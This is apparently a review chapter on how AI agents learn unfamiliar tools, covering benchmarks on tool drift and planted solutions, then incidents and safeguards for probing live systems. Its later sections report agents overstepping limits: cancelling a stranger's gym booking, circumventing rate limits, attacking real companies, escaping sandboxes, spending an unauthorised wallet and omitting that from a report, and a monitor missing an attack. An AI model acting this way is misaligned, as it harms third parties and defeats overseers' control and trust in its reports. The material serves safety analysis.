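Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much one well-chosen test input helps catch wrong repairs to code in *Accepted but Wrong*. They collected 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite, many of which alter a program's output without causing an error. For example, after one change, a label that used to print as `Priority.HIGH` prints as 3. The researchers then built candidate repairs from a set of code fragments and counted how many wrong ones a test accepted. A test on typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input aimed at the change described in the release notes cut this to 6.5%. Three inputs written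 by GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model that had read the release notes, did about as well, at 7.0%.

The extra input caught a smaller share of the stronger model's own mistakes. When models wrote whole programs, it cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6-luna, which made few mistakes. An undocumented tool also has no release notes, so the model has to work out which input might expose an error.

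During a task, agents often accept wrong values. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted one fault into each of a series of multi-step BFCL tasks and had a language model judge whether the agent treated the response as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error. With a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60% or a list with an entry missing, they did so in 58.8%. But they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. If they would have complained at that rate anyway, the share of wrong values they really noticed is about

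(0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44

and the same calculation gives 0.88 for explicit errors.

Reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions, but changed their plans more often and recovered about equally well. Prompting two Claude models to check every result made no difference. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Still, a specific rule, such as having software flag any running time above 600 minutes, seems more likely to work than a general reminder.

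Agents need to take similar care with empty responses. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents against tool faults, counts it as a failure if an agent treats an empty result as a negative answer. If `search_person` finds nobody, the agent should report that the database has no record of Ana Reyes, rather than that no such director exists.

### Three gaps between seeing a tool and using it well

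A failed task doesn't show whether the model never tried the tool, tried it and learned nothing useful, or had the evidence and still made a mistake. Mao and colleagues define a gap for each case. They take one fact about a tool at a time, such as that `film_details` gives some running times in seconds, and record five events:

- D: the model saw the tool's documentation or interface.
- I: the model investigated the fact.
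- Q: it obtained usable evidence for the fact.
- O: a later task gave the agent an occasion to apply it.
- U: the agent applied it correctly.

The gaps are the failure rates along this chain:

G₁ = 1 − Pr(I | D)

G₂ = 1 − Pr(Q | I)

G₃ = 1 − Pr(U | Q, O)

Suppose that a model reads documentation relevant to 100 such facts, investigates 80 and gets usable evidence for 40. Later tasks offer 50 occasions to apply that evidence, and the model gets 30 of them right. Then G₁ is 0.2, G₂ is 0.5 and G₃ is 0.4. The model investigates most of the facts but chooses its probes badly, so better inputs would help more than a larger budget of similar probes. The false note about `person_credits` belongs under G₂, because the model called the tool and the response could not settle the question.

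A low G₃ doesn't prove that the stored evidence helped, because an agent can act correctly by luck or from general knowledge. The coverage scores from the same paper grade what an agent did during a task and don't estimate any of the gaps.

### Tools that change after the model has learned them

The discussion of gaps also assumes that the tool stays the same. Drift is a change in a tool's name or behaviour after the model has learned it, and it can suddenly make a correct note about the tool wrong.

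Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an early benchmark for this in *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 change the names, parameters and response formats of a set of tools, and gave the tested models only the old documentation. They distinguished invocation errors from deprecation errors. An invocation error means that the call was wrong, so the model should correct its arguments. A deprecation error means that the tool no longer exists, so the model should correct its notes, usually using the replacement named in the error message. The researchers trained models on runs that handled both kinds of error, and gave them a tool for rewriting the documentation in their context.

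Interface changes mostly cause failures that ordinary software can detect. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) covers renamed fields, outdated examples in descriptions and irrelevant extra tools. A program that validates calls could detect all but two of the 67 failures these changes caused in the main model on two benchmarks.

A schema check could not detect a change of meaning, such as `film_details` switching from minutes to seconds, because the schema would still specify a number. To catch this, a developer's software could repeat a few stored read-only calls before each batch of tasks and compare the results. A film's running time changing from 118 last week to 7,080 today would reveal the switch. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes two simpler checks, version tracking and schema validation for stored tool records, as essential but rarely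 implemented.

### ScrambleToolBench

In July 2026, *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* listed as untested the case where a tool changes while the agent's memory still describes the old version. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published the next month, comes close to testing it. It gives agents 28 simulated tools for jobs such as reading files and checking network connections, and replaces each tool's name with a label like `fn_3d8a`. It also disguises the parameters, the response fields and the words for success and failure. A call with the wrong parameters returns an error that lists the right ones.

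An agent gets five tasks in a row, with up to 100 actions for each, and completes the episode only if it solves all five. The researchers ran 20 episodes per model and added three difficulties, first separately and then together:

- **Reshuffling:** between tasks, seven of the 28 tools swap names.
- **Random failures:** 15% of valid calls return a timeout.
- **Time limits:** after a certain call, the agent has ten actions to finish the task before the environment resets.

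| Condition | Mean of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real names | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden names | 32% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Hidden names and reshuffling | 23% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Hidden names and random failures | 26% | 100% | 85% | 5% |
| Hidden names and time limits | 19% | 70% | 65% | 5% |
| Everything combined | 3% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

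Hiding the names accounts for 61 of the 90 points in the fall from 93% to 3%, so change explains less of the fall than it first appears. Six of the 15 models completed no episodes once the names were hidden, so reshuffling could not lower their scores further. The best models coped well with each difficulty alone, but the combination is much harder, partly because an agent can no longer tell whether a call failed by chance or because the tool has moved. Even with the difficulties combined, Claude Sonnet 5 solved an average of 2.85 tasks before failing.

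The newest models in the table are Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It leaves out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which lead some of the benchmarks with longer chains. Since Sonnet 5 already scored perfectly under reshuffling alone, only the combined condition leaves much room to tell newer models apart.

### Tracing a reshuffle

The swaps follow a pattern that an agent could exploit. Each selected tool takes over the name of the next one, and the last takes the name of the first. Suppose a film database has four tools, which an agent has learned as follows:

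- `fn_1` is `search_person`
- `fn_2` is `person_credits`
- `fn_3` is `film_details`
- `fn_4` is `film_cast`

After a reshuffle, the agent needs `search_person`. It recognises each tool by the fields in its response, which stay the same:

| Call | Tool that responds | That tool's old name |
|---|---|---|
| `fn_1` | `film_cast` | `fn_4` |
| `fn_4` | `film_details` | `fn_3` |
| `fn_3` | `person_credits` | `fn_2` |
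| `fn_2` | `search_person` | |

When the agent finds a tool under a new name, the tool's old name must now run something else, so the agent tries that name next. Because every name runs exactly one tool, repeating this step eventually leads to the missing tool. The agent doesn't need to know how many tools moved, and by the end it has corrected its whole list.

A cycle of k tools costs k − 1 extra calls to trace. Trying the other names at random costs M/2 extra calls on average, where M is the number of tools. With four tools, guessing is therefore cheaper, at two extra calls against three. In the benchmark, tracing takes six extra calls and guessing takes 14. A task there needs four tools, and the chance that at least one of them has moved is

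1 − C(21, 4) / C(28, 4) ≈ 0.71

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tools from n. Tracing should thus cost about 0.71 × 6 ≈ 4.25 extra actions per task.

Toh and colleagues put the agents' overhead at 7.5 times this figure for Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.6 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They counted every action beyond the five that a task requires, including actions that both models wasted even when nothing moved. Subtracting that waste lowers the overhead to about 4.8 and 4.4 times the figure, respectively. Tracing also requires a complete list, but by the end of the first task the two models had worked out only 21 or 22 of the 28 tools.

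Neither model showed much sign of tracing, even where it was possible. Gemini called the next name in the chain within three actions 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% expected from random choice. Sonnet did so 14.1% of the time, compared with 10.6%. The experiment is a fair test of deduction but a poor model of software updates, which seldom rotate names among working tools and more often make an old name stop working.

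### Effects of memory and longer reasoning

In a further test, four of the models could keep notes on what each tool does and on how they had solved earlier tasks. This raised average completion by 14 points under reshuffling and by 9 points with everything combined. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 20% to 50% in the combined condition, or from four episodes to ten.

Notes can also preserve mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called outdated names 2.38 times per task without notes and 2.76 times with them, although for Qwen 3.6 27B the figure fell from 3.67 to 2.05. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes cleared its list of tool names when it detected signs of another reshuffle, but this also discarded the three quarters of the names that had not changed.

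Longer reasoning helped a lot under reshuffling. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of episodes at its lowest reasoning setting and 90% at its highest, while Sonnet 5 went from 60% to 100%. The models kept searching without tracing, which fits the researchers' description of the change as more brute-force search. The researchers also say this search takes more tokens, but their own figures show hardly any increase per solved task. Gemini used about 3,300 tokens at every setting, and Sonnet used 13,274 at the lowest and 11,652 at the highest.

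### Noticing a change and acting on it

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested changes that look more like ordinary maintenance. Their agents type commands into a computer. A program examines a successful run, finds something the agent relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder, and changes it. The task stays the same and can still be solved, but the agent isn't told about the change.

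On the easiest of three task sets, average success over seven models fell from 84.1% on the unchanged tasks to 53.4% on the changed ones. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and its score is probably inflated because it also built the tasks, and the researchers kept only those it could solve at least once. Success on the original tasks poorly predicted how well a model adapted. GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6 solved 94.5% and 92.7% of the unchanged tasks, but 61.9% and 74.7% of the changed ones.

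Agents usually noticed that something had changed. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% and Grok in only 47.1%. Weaker models often repeated the command that had just failed. When the instructions described the change, agents recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance. A developer who knows that a tool has changed should therefore tell the agent, even without knowing how it should respond.

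Training can also help if it includes changed tasks. Ordinary practice raised Qwen3-8B's success on unchanged tasks from 36.3% to 56.9%, but on changed tasks only from 7.1% to 11.1%. When half of the practice tasks were changed versions, success on changed tasks reached 27.6%, and success on unchanged tasks was almost as high as with ordinary practice. In a similar setup, having the model label each action, for instance as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, raised success on changed tasks to 37.9%.

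### Agents that ignore a planted solution

In these experiments, agents had to deal with the change because it blocked their progress. They may do worse with useful information that they can ignore. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted the complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. For Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, they put a file called `solution.sh` in the working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command described in its help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

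The table shows how often agents came across the solution, and how often they opened the file or called the command:

| Model | Terminal-Bench: saw / used | SWE-Bench: saw / used | AppWorld: saw / used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% / 37.1% | 98.2% / 17.4% | 97.5% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6% / 49.9% | 53.4% / 5.9% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, trained on terminal tasks | 79.7% / 50.3% | 93.9% / 14.8% | 90.8% / 6.3% |

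In AppWorld, agents saw the offer in over 90% of runs and took it up in under 7%. The planted command raised gpt-oss-120b's success there only from 40.5% to 43.1%. Several things affected how often agents used what they found:

- **Extra tools:** with a file editor as well as the command line, gpt-oss-120b fixed more bugs but used the solution less. The rate fell from 17.4% to 11.3% in one agent program and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another.
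- **Reasoning effort:** on Terminal-Bench, the same model used the solution in 11.1% of runs at low effort and 37.1% at high effort. In AppWorld it stayed near zero at every level.
- **Instructions:** telling gpt-oss-120b to investigate every file it found raised use on Terminal-Bench from 23.1% to 37.1%. The same instruction raised success on the original tasks, with nothing planted, from 40.0% to 44.5%.
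- **Training data:** Command A Reasoning, a model from the company Cohere, used the AppWorld solution at least once in ten attempts on 26.9% of tasks after training on AppWorld, and on 41.5% after training on more varied terminal tasks. The narrower training gave better results on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but slightly worse ones over ten (65.8% against 69.0%).

The researchers tried three kinds of training to make agents use such discoveries, including adding and removing files partway through a task, but none worked.

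### Lack of curiosity or proper restraint

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. But an agent that leaves an answer key alone could be behaving well, since someone who asks it to fix a bug may not want it to copy the answer. A file labelled as the answer also looks like a trap. AgentCheck fails agents that obey instructions hidden in a tool's response, so a test of environmental curiosity could penalise the caution that AgentCheck rewards.

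The researchers used GLM-4.7 to analyze the agents' reasoning in runs where the agents came across a solution but didn't use it. The analysis found no runs in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 suspected a trap, and at most 4.9% in which they preferred to do the work themselves. In AppWorld, the reasoning never mentioned the solution in 78.3% of these runs for gpt-oss-120b and 99.6% for GLM-4.7.

Two problems weaken this evidence. None of the judge's five categories covers an agent that thinks it isn't allowed to use the answer. An agent's silence is also hard to interpret, because Kraishan notes that earlier research found reasoning models only sometimes mention the hints that influenced them.

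Two other experiments are more convincing. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers renamed the file to `README.md`, a name that agents open routinely and that gives no hint of cheating. Use hardly changed, at 37.5%. They also prompted the agent, when it first came across the solution, to consider whether anything it had seen might be relevant. This raised use from 37.1% to 53.3% without giving permission for anything. Telling agents to look for the file and run it raised use to 95%, but that instruction removes both inattention and lack of permission.

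Inattention therefore seems to explain much of the result on Terminal-Bench. Whether it explains the result on AppWorld is less clear, because the rates are lowest there and nobody ran these two tests. A high rate is also not always desirable, since an agent that uses whatever it finds may use a password that someone left in a file. A fairer test would plant information that nobody could object to the agent using, such as a note that `film_details` now returns seconds. If an agent read that note and still compared 118 with 7,080, restraint could not explain the mistake.

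### What should count as curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, want to reserve the word for something more demanding. Their position paper, from November 2026, argues that current agents explore by chance. Sampling more answers or searching a tree produces more varied actions, but the model's weights stay the same, and nothing directs the agent towards what it has yet to learn. Drawing on older work in reinforcement learning, they set four conditions for a curious agent, each with a test that treats the agent as a black box:

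| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| It predicts how the environment will respond. | Ask for a prediction before each action and score it. |
| Its predictions improve through interaction. | Compare its errors with those of an agent that did not see the responses. |
| It chooses actions for what they will teach it. | Offer actions of similar value to the task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. |
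| What it learns outlasts the context. | Clear the context but keep the stored notes, and check whether its predictions are still good. |

A fifth condition, that the agent decides for itself what is worth investigating, applies only to open-ended work such as scientific research.

By this standard, the planted solutions don't measure curiosity, because an agent could copy an answer without learning anything about its environment, or ignore the answer while carefully testing its tools. Nobody asked the agents to predict anything, so the experiment can't show whether their predictions improved. Amayuelas and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that tool-using agents don't measurably improve their predictions.

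The strongest objection to their position is that a model does learn within its context. After one response from `film_details`, it can predict the field names in the next, although its weights have not changed. The authors accept that this could meet the first two conditions. They argue that it fails the third, because the agent still chooses its actions to finish the task, and the fourth, because the improvement disappears with the context. They also concede that when the relevant computation happens inside a model, they can conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which is weaker than the paper's main claim.

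Useful tool learning may not require curiosity in this sense. Lightweight Tool Probing kept most of its benefit with random calls, which work well for facts that almost any response reveals, such as field names. But random calls are a poor way to check whether `person_credits` includes acting roles, because a call for someone who has only directed won't correct the false note.

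## Preventing harm while a model explores tools

When every tool only returns data, a badly chosen probe wastes little more than time. Other tools change something each time they run, so an agent that calls one to find out what it does makes the change before it sees the response. Some agents caused harm this way in 2026. Others caused harm by going beyond what anyone had permitted, or because a test environment had an internet connection that nobody knew about.

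### What an unknown call can do

An unfamiliar call could have any of these effects:

- **It may delete something.** A tool called `clean_credits` could tidy the layout of a list or remove entries from it.
- **It may pay.** HODL FM, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that in February 2026 an experimental trading agent sent all its tokens, a six-figure sum, to a stranger who had asked for a small donation.
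- **It may send a message.** The software engineer Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, access to his text messages. According to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts.
- **It may disclose information.** Fortune (2026) describes agents that requested one page of Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times. Their queries, including one user's access key, ended up in a log that anyone could read.
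- **It may overload a service.** The Centre for Humanitarian Data, which runs a UN site for sharing data, had surges in demand of 20 to 30 times the normal level in 2025. It links them to AI bots in general, so the figure doesn't isolate agents that were probing tools.

A call that only reads data can still disclose information or overload a service. Documentation may omit side effects, so it is an unreliable guide to these risks.

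### Permission, reversal and cost

Whether a probe is acceptable depends on whether the right people authorised it, whether anyone can undo it, and who would be harmed if it went wrong.

Users can only authorise an agent to do what they are allowed to do themselves. Someone with an account on a film database, for example, can let an agent change their own reviews, but not other people's. Even if a tool accepts a call, the agent may not have permission to make it, because software often fails to check who is making the call.

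Whether anyone can undo a call depends on what they saved and what access they have. An agent can restore a film record if it kept a copy, but it can't recall a sent email. A review that it deletes and reposts gets a new date and may lose its replies. The database's operator might be able to recover the original review from a backup that the agent can't reach.

The harm an action does matters separately from whether it can be undone, because the harm may fall on someone who had no say. A user who loses their own review at least chose to use an agent, while another reviewer may never learn why theirs disappeared. An agent does no harm by spending one dollar of the user's money on an agreed test, even though the spending is irreversible, but it would be wrong to cancel a stranger's booking even if the operator can restore it.

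### Two cases of learning an unfamiliar system

A probe can itself cause harm. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), drawing on an ABC News report, describes a case at an Australian gym. A man named Andrew asked an OpenClaw agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to book a popular class. The agent explored the booking system and found that it accepted reservations well beyond the normal window. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent cancelled the place of the person at the top and explained that it had been testing whether the system would allow this.

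The agent learned that the system didn't check who owned a reservation by removing a stranger's, which moved Andrew up to third. The agent couldn't put the other person back when Andrew asked it to.

Andrew had authorised a booking and had not asked the agent to remove anyone, although it's hard to see how he could have reached the top without someone else losing out. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, says in its advisory on the case (ASD, 2026) that the user did not explicitly approve the removal and the agent could not reverse it. The public account rests mainly on Andrew and the agent's messages to him. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* notes that neither Anthropic nor the maker of the booking software had responded to requests for comment.

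The other case concerns UNCTADstat, the public statistics site of UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD). *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that the engineer Rowan Howard-Jones traced more than 16,000 scans of the site between 13 April and 19 June to agents that OpenAI very probably ran. The agents wanted public figures, such as an index of countries' productive capacities. They didn't know how the site's programming interface worked, so they guessed at its fields, which is black-box probing on a live service. The site limited 82 of the requests, but the agents kept going and found ways around its blocks.

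The data was open to everyone, but the blocks were a sign that the operator didn't want agents to collect it this way. UNCTAD later said that OpenAI had notified it of the activity, according to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026), which removes most of the doubt about whose agents they were. UNCTAD also said that no confidential information had leaked and that the service had kept running. The 16,000 scans over 68 days averaged about 235 a day, or one every six minutes. A public website can normally handle that, though some scans probably came in faster bursts.

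People still disagree about whether to call this hacking. Howard-Jones stopped short of using the word. According to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *独立报告：OpenAI智能体攻击联合国网站* (2026), Alex Stamos, who teaches cybersecurity at Stanford, considered it close to hacking but really very aggressive data collection. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and that most of the agent activity it had examined so far was routine research.

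### Failures of goals or permissions

Other incidents did not stem mainly from an agent's lack of knowledge about a tool. On 26 June, an internal OpenAI research model was updating an app for trading cryptocurrency and needed to pay fees on Sepolia, a practice network whose tokens have little real value. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model failed to get free tokens and then paid from a wallet it had no permission to use. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) notes that the model also left the spending out of its report.

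The loss to the wallet's owner was tiny, because the tokens had no market value. Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* (2026) notes that OpenAI still classed the act as unauthorised use, a milder term than the headlines' "robbed" and "stole". OpenAI was right to take it seriously. Unlike the agents that ignored planted solutions, this one used something that belonged to another person, and then hid that by not mentioning it.

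The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found much more serious behaviour in July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for accepting it. A human maintainer rejected the code.

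AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the challenge could not be solved within its intended limits. This doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, which also occurred in some runs where the agents had the instructions they needed.

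AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but outsiders had to deal with the attempts, and GitHub, which hosts the project, helped clean up. It is unclear what the agents were allowed to do. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, OpenAI said its agents had broken rules on internet access, but AISI writes that it had not specifically told them to avoid the open internet. One of the two actions that OpenAI describes involved an access token that another company's agent had left in public. The programmer Simon Willison found attacks on real targets unsurprising, given open internet access and no filters. AISI doesn't yet know when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how likely such behaviour is outside tests.

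Anthropic had the opposite problem in its own tests, where it told its agents that they had no internet access when they did. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with the partner that built the test environment. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each test, the agent had to find a secret on a fictional target's computers, and the prompt didn't specify which systems it could attack.

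| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database |
| An internal research model | broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
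| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It has since changed its assessment, and now thinks the models were biased towards treating the internet as simulated and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, is investigating them.

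These agents also drew false conclusions from probing. The research model spent a lot of time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided it was inside a replica of the whole internet. Mythos 5 treated the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that someone had staged them. Yet separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they read the same tool responses one at a time, without the history of the task. A developer could therefore have a second model judge from the responses alone whether an agent has left its test environment.

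### Begin in a sandbox that can be reset

The best place to try an unknown tool is a sandbox, because the developer can restore the earlier state after a destructive call. A sandbox can also reveal effects that the tool's response leaves out. If S₀ is the state before the call and S₁ the state after it, software can list every record x that differs:

changes = {x : S₀(x) ≠ S₁(x)}

Suppose a tool for deleting reviews returns only "success". The list of changes it made might show that it removed the review, updated the film's average rating and queued an email. An agent that read only the response would not learn about the new rating or the email.

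Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents. AISI's experience is consistent with this, since no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, and the trouble came through the internet connection AISI had left open.

Building a sandbox and keeping it up to date take work. It may be impossible to build one for somebody else's service, such as the gym's booking system, which Andrew could not have copied.

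A sandbox may also differ from the live system. The copy may contain only tidy records, have its email switched off, or give the test user more rights than a real one. Even a perfect copy may not reveal a rare effect, just as a few probes can miss an unusual record. If a share q of calls does some hidden damage, setting the chance that n random probes all miss it, (1 − q)ⁿ, to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

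After 30 harmless probes, a developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate of damaging calls is below about 9.5%. After 300, the limit falls to about 1%, which would still allow around ten damaging calls per thousand on the live system.

The sandbox may unexpectedly have a live internet connection. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. Telling the model that it has no internet access does not isolate it. A developer should block all outgoing connections except those the agent needs, and try to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox before the agent starts. AISI is building finer network controls for these tests and now requires a reason for granting internet access.

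Some agents can also escape isolated test environments. In July, OpenAI's models did so through a previously unknown security flaw, then entered systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel is more concerned that current training can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions, a problem that better network settings would not fix.

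### Use test accounts on a live system

Without a sandbox, an agent can probe the live system using the developer's own accounts and records. Andrew's agent could have used two test accounts on the waitlist for a gym class that nobody else wanted, and tried to cancel one account's booking from the other. It would have found the same flaw without taking a stranger's place. The gym would still have to agree to the test, because looking for security flaws in somebody else's system can be unauthorised whichever accounts the agent uses.

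Test accounts cost less than a copy of the whole system, though some services forbid duplicate accounts or require a real payment card. But a test account doesn't confine the agent. The gym's system let one customer cancel another's place, so an agent with a test account could have done the same harm.

Test money has a similar limit. The tokens in the OpenAI case were worthless, so the loss was small, but the wallet still belonged to someone else. The model turned to that wallet after failing to get free tokens, so giving the model enough tokens at the start might have prevented the problem. Developers should also supply everything else the test needs, such as email addresses they control for any messages the tools might send.

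### Make read-only calls first

An agent should learn what it can from calls that only return data before it changes anything. The 16,000 scans of the UN site apparently did less damage than one cancellation at the gym. Reading first also gives the agent valid identifiers and shows it what normal records look like, so it needs fewer risky calls later.

The most reliable way to enforce a read-only stage is to give the agent an access key that the service accepts only for reading. A rule based on tool names would allow a tool such as `get_report` that emails the report to a whole department. The drawback of a read-only stage is that the agent can't learn what the other tools do until it ends.

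Restricting an agent to read-only internet access is harder, because no single service controls what it can do. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) describes an environment where OpenAI intended agents to read web pages but not write to them. The agents found they could still post on a German programming wiki. They used it as a message board and continued after its administrator began deleting their pages.

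### Set limits on spending and call rates

Limits restrict the damage from a misunderstanding that earlier precautions missed. If an agent can make at most n calls, each costing no more than c, and has a total budget of B, then

maximum loss = min(nc, B)

An agent that can make 50 calls at up to $2 each could spend $100, but a prepaid balance of $20 limits its loss to $20. A limit on the size of each transfer would have stopped the trading agent from sending its entire holding to a stranger. The payment service or the developer's software has to enforce such limits, because an agent may misunderstand an instruction about money just as it may misunderstand a tool.

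A call limit has to cover all of a developer's agents together. Fifty agents that each keep to a limit of ten calls a minute can still send a service 500 calls a minute. The developer shouldn't rely on the service to slow them down. UNCTADstat limited only about 0.5% of the scans, and the agents continued anyway. It is safer for the developer's software to stop every agent when a service refuses a request, so that a person can find out why.

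The main drawback is that exploration takes longer. Simulated trial and error can make up to 240 calls per tool, which takes 24 minutes at ten calls a minute. That is a short delay for knowledge that an agent will use many times. Limits on calls or spending also don't restrict what each call does, and a single call can do harm, as when the gym agent removed a stranger from the list.

### Ask a person before an irreversible call

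Some tool calls can't be undone but still need to be tested live. ASD advises people to review and approve what an agent does, especially when it deals with outside services or other users, and to give agents only low-risk tasks. ASD gives no figures on how often reviewers catch dangerous requests.

In one case from AISI's tests, human review worked when the maintainer refused the malicious code. But the maintainer was a member of the public who had never agreed to supervise AISI's agents. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

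Approval takes a reviewer's attention, and it works only if the request contains enough accurate information. "Cancel reservation 8841?" looks harmless to a reviewer who assumes the reservation is their own. The software should look up the record and show whose it is rather than rely on the agent's description, which may omit important facts, as when OpenAI's model left the borrowed tokens out of its report. If nobody knows what a tool does, approving a call to it is a guess, so the tool has to be tried in a sandbox first.

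A user also cannot give permission on behalf of others. If the gym agent had asked Andrew first and he had agreed, the stranger would still have lost their place.

Software can check calls that people don't have time to review. Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents and found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The ones in Claude Code, its programming agent, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 attack because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Since Anthropic already knew what to look for, monitors could do worse on a new kind of incident.

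Better models reduce the need for these safeguards but don't eliminate it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how well these rates predict behaviour on real systems.

### A safe plan for `delete_review`

Suppose the film database gains a tool called `delete_review`, which accepts a `review_id` and has no description. The `film_details` tool lists the IDs of each film's reviews. The model has to find out what the new tool deletes, whose reviews it can delete, and what else a call changes.

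1. **Agree on the limits.** The developer asks the database's operator for permission. The agent's instructions list the records it may change and tell it to stop if the system refuses a request.
2. **Build the sandbox.** The developer makes a copy with invented films and reviews by two test users, A and B, whose email addresses belong to the developer. The reviews have identifiers that don't exist in the live database, so if the tool turns out to have a live connection, an attempt to delete one should find nothing. The developer also checks that outgoing connections fail.
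3. **Read from the live database.** With a read-only key, the agent makes one call to `search_person`, one to `person_credits` and 14 to `film_details`. At ten calls a minute, this takes under two minutes. The agent compares the response formats with those in the sandbox, and the developer corrects any differences.
4. **Delete in the sandbox.** The agent writes down a prediction before each probe. The software compares the state before and after the call, then resets the sandbox.

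The first probe uses a valid identifier, to confirm that deletions affect the copy. The agent tries a call without an identifier last, because that could delete the most. The results might look like this:

| Probe, signed in as user A | Prediction | What changes in this invented example |
|---|---|---|
| delete one of A's reviews | the review disappears | the review disappears, the film's average rating changes, and A gets an email |
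| delete the same review twice | the second call returns an error | the second call returns an error and changes nothing |
| delete one of B's reviews | the tool refuses | the tool deletes the review and emails B |
| leave out the identifier | the tool returns an error | the tool deletes all of A's reviews |

The last two results are dangerous, so the agent stops and the developer reports them to the operator. As with the duplicate films, the developer's software then rejects any deletion that isn't on an approved list, including calls with no identifier.

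The developer still needs one live test, because the real database may behave differently from the copy. The developer posts a throwaway review from a test account and puts only that review's identifier on the approved list, with a limit of one deletion. The software shows a person the review's text, author and film, and waits for approval. After the call, the agent reads the film's record again to check that the other reviews are still there. The deletion is permanent, but the operator has agreed to the test and only the developer loses anything.

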